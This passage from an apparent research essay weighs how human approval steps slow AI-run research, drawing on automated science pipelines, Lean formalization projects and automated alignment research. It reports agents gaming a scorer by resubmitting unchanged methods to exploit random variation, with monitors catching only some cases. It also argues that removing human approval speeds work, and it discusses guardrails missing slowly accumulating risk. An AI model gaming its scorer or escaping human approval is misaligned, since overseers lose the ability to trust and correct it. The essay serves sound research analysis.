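| Three checkpoints | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Before the experiment only | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| After the experiment only | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Six key decisions | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Eight stages | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a few well-placed interventions work better than either full automation or constant supervision. The comparison with full automation is plausible, but the one with constant supervision rests on seven papers against five. The acceptance scores are also questionable. In the case they describe in detail, the score came from the pipeline's own quality check, one of the stages that received expert input. In a separate test without the check for invented numbers, the pipeline accepted five papers instead of three, and three of the five contained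 values that no experiment had produced.

That detailed case, on how to choose between models when data are scarce, also shows what the scripted expert added. The automatic run compared eight methods, got identical results and wrote the paper anyway. In the guided run, the script included an instruction to check that the methods gave different results, and the final paper contained a real comparison. An experienced researcher would know to check this, so the gain came from expertise. In another test, more computing helped less than expert guidance had. The team ran the automatic version three times on each topic and kept the best paper, and the pipeline accepted three of ten.

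None of these experiments isolates autonomy. Zhu's comes closest, but the person both stopped the system and contributed judgement. In Liu's, a script replaced the person and answered at once, so even requiring approval at every stage could not show the effect of waiting.

A robotics project offers one way to separate a researcher's judgement from the wait for it. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes a research loop that consults a stored model of one researcher's taste whenever it has to choose a direction. It also describes a comparison of the loop with and without this model. With the model, the system gets some of the researcher's judgement without waiting. None of these studies includes the fair test's approval-only group, which adds the wait without the judgement.

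## Where acting without waiting for a person changes the result

None of the experiments so far measured how much waiting for a person slows a project, but simple arithmetic gives a good idea of it. Suppose a person takes 8 hours to review each result and approve the next step. Two projects each need 30 experiments, each depending on the result of the one before.

| Experiment | Total without approvals | Total with approvals |
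|---|---|---|
| 14-day test on living cells | 420 days | 430 days |
| 10-minute computer experiment | 5 hours | 245 hours |

In the cell laboratory, the work takes fourteen months and the approvals add ten days, a delay that one late delivery could also cause. GPT-5's six rounds with Ginkgo's robots took six months, so an 8-hour wait before each round would have added two days in total.

Waiting for approvals makes the computer project take 49 times as long, and it can also change what the project finds. In a week, the system could run about 1,000 experiments unattended but only 20 with approvals. ERA, Google's program-writing system, took 429 attempts to find a combination of methods that helped its best program win. An 8-hour wait for approval before every attempt would have added 143 days, and most teams would have stopped long before then.

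### Approving several experiments at once

If the 30 computer experiments don't depend on each other, a person can approve them together. Approving them in groups of five cuts the total from 245 hours to 53, and approving all 30 at once cuts it to 13.

Batches can help even when experiments depend on each other, but then they use more computing. Suppose an engineer wants to know the load at which a simulated bridge collapses, and there are 1,024 possible answers. The method that needs the fewest tests is to test the middle of the range, discard the half that the result rules out, and repeat. This takes ten tests, each of which depends on the last. The engineer could instead run 31 evenly spaced tests at once, which narrows the range to a thirty-second of its size, and then do the same again, for a total of 62 tests in two rounds.

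| Tests in each batch | Batches | Total tests | Time, with an 8-hour approval per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 82 hours |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 16 hours |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 | 8 hours |

The times are for batches whose tests all run simultaneously. The engineer should use batches if a test costs a few cents, but waiting is cheaper if each test costs $10,000.

The engineer could also approve a plan that covers every possible result. With two possible results per experiment, a five-step plan contains 31 experiments, few enough for a person to read. A 30-step plan contains more than a billion, so the only practical option is to approve a rule for choosing experiments, such as "test the middle of the remaining range". A system that follows such a rule needs no further decisions from a person, so it has some autonomy within the limits the engineer set.

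Some projects can't be fully planned in advance. When a program crashes, for example, the fix depends on the error message, and nobody can list every possible error beforehand. The system must then either wait for a person at every step or decide for itself what to do next.

### The case for agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen compares "tool AIs", which answer questions and leave every action to people, with "agent AIs", which act on their own. Google Maps is like a tool AI because it suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Branwen expects agents to win because they save time and because acting makes them more intelligent.

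The argument about time uses Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the time that part takes. If a person accounts for half the delay in a share-trading system, a faster program can at most double the system's speed. In the computer project above, approvals take 98% of the time, so even infinitely fast experiments would save only 2%. As AI gets faster, a company therefore gains more by removing the person.

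Branwen also thinks people may eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with help from a chess program. They once contributed a lot by choosing among the program's suggested moves, but from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided the games.

Branwen supports the claim about intelligence with what the essay calls a "trivial proof". An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best possible agent must be at least as good as the best possible tool, and better wherever acting helps. This is correct about the best possible systems, but the system that developers actually get from training may use its extra options badly. Branwen adds the condition that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. Smith's research loop is a good counterexample in practice, because it could have written a program straight away but did worse than single attempts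 by the same model.

Branwen's argument about data is stronger. A fixed dataset consists mostly of routine cases, which a system soon learns to predict and then gains little from. A system that chooses its own examples can concentrate on cases where its predictions are uncertain. On some simple problems, reducing the error to a fraction ε takes about 1/ε random examples, but only on the order of log(1/ε) examples chosen by the system. In the bridge problem, for example, ten well-chosen loads give as much information as roughly a thousand random ones. Researchers who check a medical trial's results along the way can similarly stop it after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need.

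Branwen's best example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's leading Go players. Its developers first trained it to predict human players' moves, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, partly because it reached positions that never appeared in the human games. A robot hand is an even clearer example, because a dataset of random arm movements would contain almost no successful grips to learn from, but a robot that repeatedly improves on its best attempt will eventually pick up the object.

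### Choosing experiments without a learned goal

LawZero argues that a system can choose its own data without being a goal-seeking agent. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that good experimental design does not require human-like agency, because a program can pick experiments by information gain.

The bridge example shows why this is plausible. With 1,024 equally likely answers, the engineer starts with 10 bits of uncertainty. Testing the middle load removes one bit, the most any yes-or-no test can, so choosing tests by information gain leads to the same tests as the halving rule. A few lines of code can apply that rule. The large saving comes from choosing each test based on the previous results, which doesn't require a network trained with rewards for success.

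Many of the "actions" in Branwen's essay are equally harmless, such as choosing which part of an image to examine, how long to compute, and which examples to train on. These choices make networks much better, but they give the system no power over the outside world, and nobody would want to approve them one by one.

AlphaGo poses a harder objection to Scientist AI. Playing against itself gave the program new positions to learn from and reinforced the moves that led to victory. Choosing experiments for information gain can replace self-play as a source of useful data, but it can't replace the reinforcement, and LawZero rules out rewarding the network for successful laboratory work. If a system can learn to repair a failing program or recognize a contaminated sample only through rewarded practice, choosing informative experiments will not be enough to teach it.

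### Does the research loop make the predictor an agent?

In a 2025 LawZero paper, Bengio and colleagues warned that feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into later queries would make it an agent, so one of their safeguards is "no persistent internal or external recurrence". But research depends on this kind of feedback. The system proposes an experiment, somebody runs it, and the result becomes part of the next query. Even if each answer is only a probability, after 30 rounds the loop has steered a laboratory towards the data that would settle the question.

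This is not very worrying if a scientist makes the decisions, because the scientist can reject a proposal, distrust a result, or drop the question. The loop's goal is the scientist's own, and the scientist uses the predictor much like a very good reference book.

However, this works only if the scientist makes the decisions. Someone who approves every suggestion unread adds 8 hours to each round, and the loop runs the same experiments as it would without them. Branwen expects people to start doing this because they check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it. Proper review also takes expert time. At an hour per decision, 30 experiments would take up most of an expert's working week.

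Scaffold code can remove the delay of waiting for a person by choosing the experiment with the highest information gain, sending it to a robot or a computer, and putting the result in the next query. This loop is an agent by LawZero's definition because it has a goal, a list of possible actions, and the Predictor's intelligence.

Bengio and colleagues accept this in their 2026 paper, which does not rule out using the Predictor in an agentic system. The loop is therefore still agentic, but its agency is explicit, in code that people can audit. This offers less than a wholly non-agentic system would, but it seems much more practical, since a research system that never responds to its own results would be nearly useless.

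In the audited loop, people must write the list of permitted experiments, and any experiment not on the list has to wait for them. The most unusual ideas, which may be the most valuable, are therefore still delayed.

Safety checks on single steps may also miss risk that builds up gradually. Suppose the guardrail allows any answer that raises the odds of a particular harm by no more than 10%. If 100 answers in a row each raised the odds by 10%, the odds would grow almost 14,000-fold, from one in a million to more than one in a hundred. The code would also need a limit on the total increase, and somebody would have to audit the whole loop, including what the robots can do.

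### Proofs that a computer can check

The clearest recent cases of long unattended work are in mathematics, where experiments are fast and a computer can check the results. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math published a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the project produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. That averages about 1,250 lines a minute, day and night, which is too fast for people to read, let alone approve line by line.

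The team did plan the proof, though. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors, eight in mathematical roles, and shows the blueprint that the team gave the agents at the start. The blueprint divides the proof into 108 milestones. It also reduces waiting, because the agents don't have to prove the results in order. One agent can assume that an earlier result is true and prove the next one while another agent is still working on the first.

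*AI writes nearly a million lines of code* (Han, 2026) describes FormaTheoria, a system from a team led by Tsinghua University that worked on the same classification. In the team's proof of one major theorem, the longest chain of dependent results has 458 levels. Waiting 8 hours for approval at each level would take 153 days in total. FormaTheoria runs independent tasks in parallel, which made it 4.2 times as fast, and pauses for a person only when something is in doubt.

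FormaTheoria, which stops for human judgement, formalized four major theorems in about seven months. One of them, the Feit–Thompson theorem, had previously taken 15 people six years. So a system that waits for human judgement can still be much faster than people alone. Axiom's system was even faster, but the difference doesn't measure how much pausing slowed FormaTheoria, because Axiom's agents started from a blueprint while FormaTheoria had to work out the structure from the original papers.

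The Axiom project also needed experts when the published proof turned out to be wrong. The team had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the literature. The most serious involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where a counterexample disproved a step in a 1986 argument. The Chinese outlet Huxiu (2026), in *AI completes the largest proof in human history*, reports that the repair involved the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon and built on a theory Solomon developed in 1976.

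This result depended on the checker and better models as well as on autonomy. Nobody would trust 43 million unread lines without the checker, which leaves people to check only that the definitions and the final statement mean what they should. In a 2024 discussion among Lean users, preserved in the *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), one participant thought the proof hopelessly long for people to formalize, but a good challenge for AI because its arguments are elementary. Lean could already have checked the proof then, so the main thing missing was a system able to write it. Better models provided that ability, and autonomy let dozens of copies use it around the clock. A single copy that asked permission for each lemma might have written equally good proofs but would hardly have finished.

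### Automated alignment research

The best experimental evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The team studied ten alignment failures, or ways AI systems don't behave as people intend, that existing tests can measure. These include deception and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when the users are wrong.

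For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposes a method for retraining a small model.
2. It writes a short paper about the method before seeing any results, so it cannot change its story afterwards.
3. Another copy of Claude reads the code and rejects methods that break the rules, for example by using test questions as training data.
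4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scores the trained model on several tests and checks that its general abilities have not declined noticeably.
6. The agents share the score and start again.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

This result depended on speed. Each search scored roughly 150 methods. If a search used the full 48 hours, each of its five agents spent about 1.6 hours per method. If every method had first waited 8 hours for a person's approval, the agents would have completed about 25 in that time. An AI handled the system's approval step, so it took little time.

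Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours for each and could not revise them after seeing results. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method did better in all seven. This advantage could come from the number of ideas alone, since the agents produced 150 per failure and the researchers about four. If both sides' ideas were equally good on average and equally varied, the best of 150 would still beat the best of four 97% of the time. Chen and colleagues rightly present the result as evidence of what agents can do at scale, not as a direct comparison.

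Another of Chen's experiments is more informative about human guidance. Agents had to start from a researcher's idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, but in Liu's experiments expert input seemed to help a lot. One likely reason for the difference is that Chen's agents got a trustworthy score after every attempt and could abandon a poor idea within hours, so the starting point mattered less. However, all 60 runs continued without people after the first idea, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of waiting for a person or of continuing expert advice.

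The results depended heavily on the scorer, which people built. They chose the failures, validated the tests, and combined the scores so that a method had to improve on all the tests to do well. When the agents optimized for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others, so with a weak scorer they could have spent 48 hours improving at the wrong thing.

Even this scorer had loopholes. The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score through random variation. None of the methods the team reported came from the detected cheating, but these figures exclude any cheating the monitors missed.

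The main experiments used only one model as the researcher, so they don't measure what a better model would add. In a smaller study, the slightly weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on alignment. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. A system can evidently improve a model somewhat more capable than itself if it can measure the result, although this study covered only the ten known failures.

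### When quality is hard to judge

In all these projects, a computer could score the quality of the work. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) calls such tasks "number-go-up" tasks and considers them suitable for delegation, even to an AI that people don't fully trust. People still have to decide which scores are worth improving.

The share of accepted ideas that are good depends on how accurate the checker is. Suppose a system produces 100 research ideas, five of which are good. A perfect checker accepts only the five good ones. A checker that is right 60% of the time about both good and bad ideas accepts three good ones and 38 bad ones, so only 7% of the accepted ideas are good. Running the system ten times as long gives ten times as many accepted ideas, but still 7% of them are good. If the checker is right 77% of the time, the share rises to 15%.

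These percentages come from a real test of research judgement, *TASTE* (2026). Baig, Joren and Benton had an AI write AI safety research proposals and asked experienced researchers to rate them. They then built 92 pairs in which one proposal was clearly preferred, using only judgements the raters had made with strong confidence. They estimate that another human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model they report, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

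Random guessing would score 50% on average, but with only 92 pairs it would often score anywhere from 40% to 60%. Even the best model was therefore barely distinguishable from guessing.

The benchmark measures agreement with researchers, though, and they may be wrong. In Si's experiment, experts preferred AI ideas on paper but liked them less once somebody had carried them out. One reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A better test would be to run both projects in each pair and see which produced more, but that would take months, and people might still disagree about which result was more valuable.

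The greatest danger of autonomy is an error that everybody misses. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research could look convincing and still contain serious systematic mistakes, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then wrongly believe that they had made a system safe. Waiting for a person helps only if the person can recognize the mistake. An approver who can judge the work no better than the system can adds delay and, perhaps worse, false confidence.

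Other tests suggest that judgement involves more than one skill. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on literature up to 2025, with research published in 2026. The models identified the topics that researchers went on to study but rarely the specific approaches. In blind reviews, experts rated the AI proposals furthest below the human papers on expected success. That comparison may favour the human papers, since researchers tend to publish projects that worked.

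Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found nearly the opposite pattern in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Hall and Myers also mention analyses in which AI now exceeds human experts at "experimental research taste". These results are hard to reconcile fully because the fields and measures differ. But researchers choose questions far less often than experiments, so leaving that choice to a person adds little delay. An 8-hour wait at the start would have added 1.4% to Axiom's 24 days.
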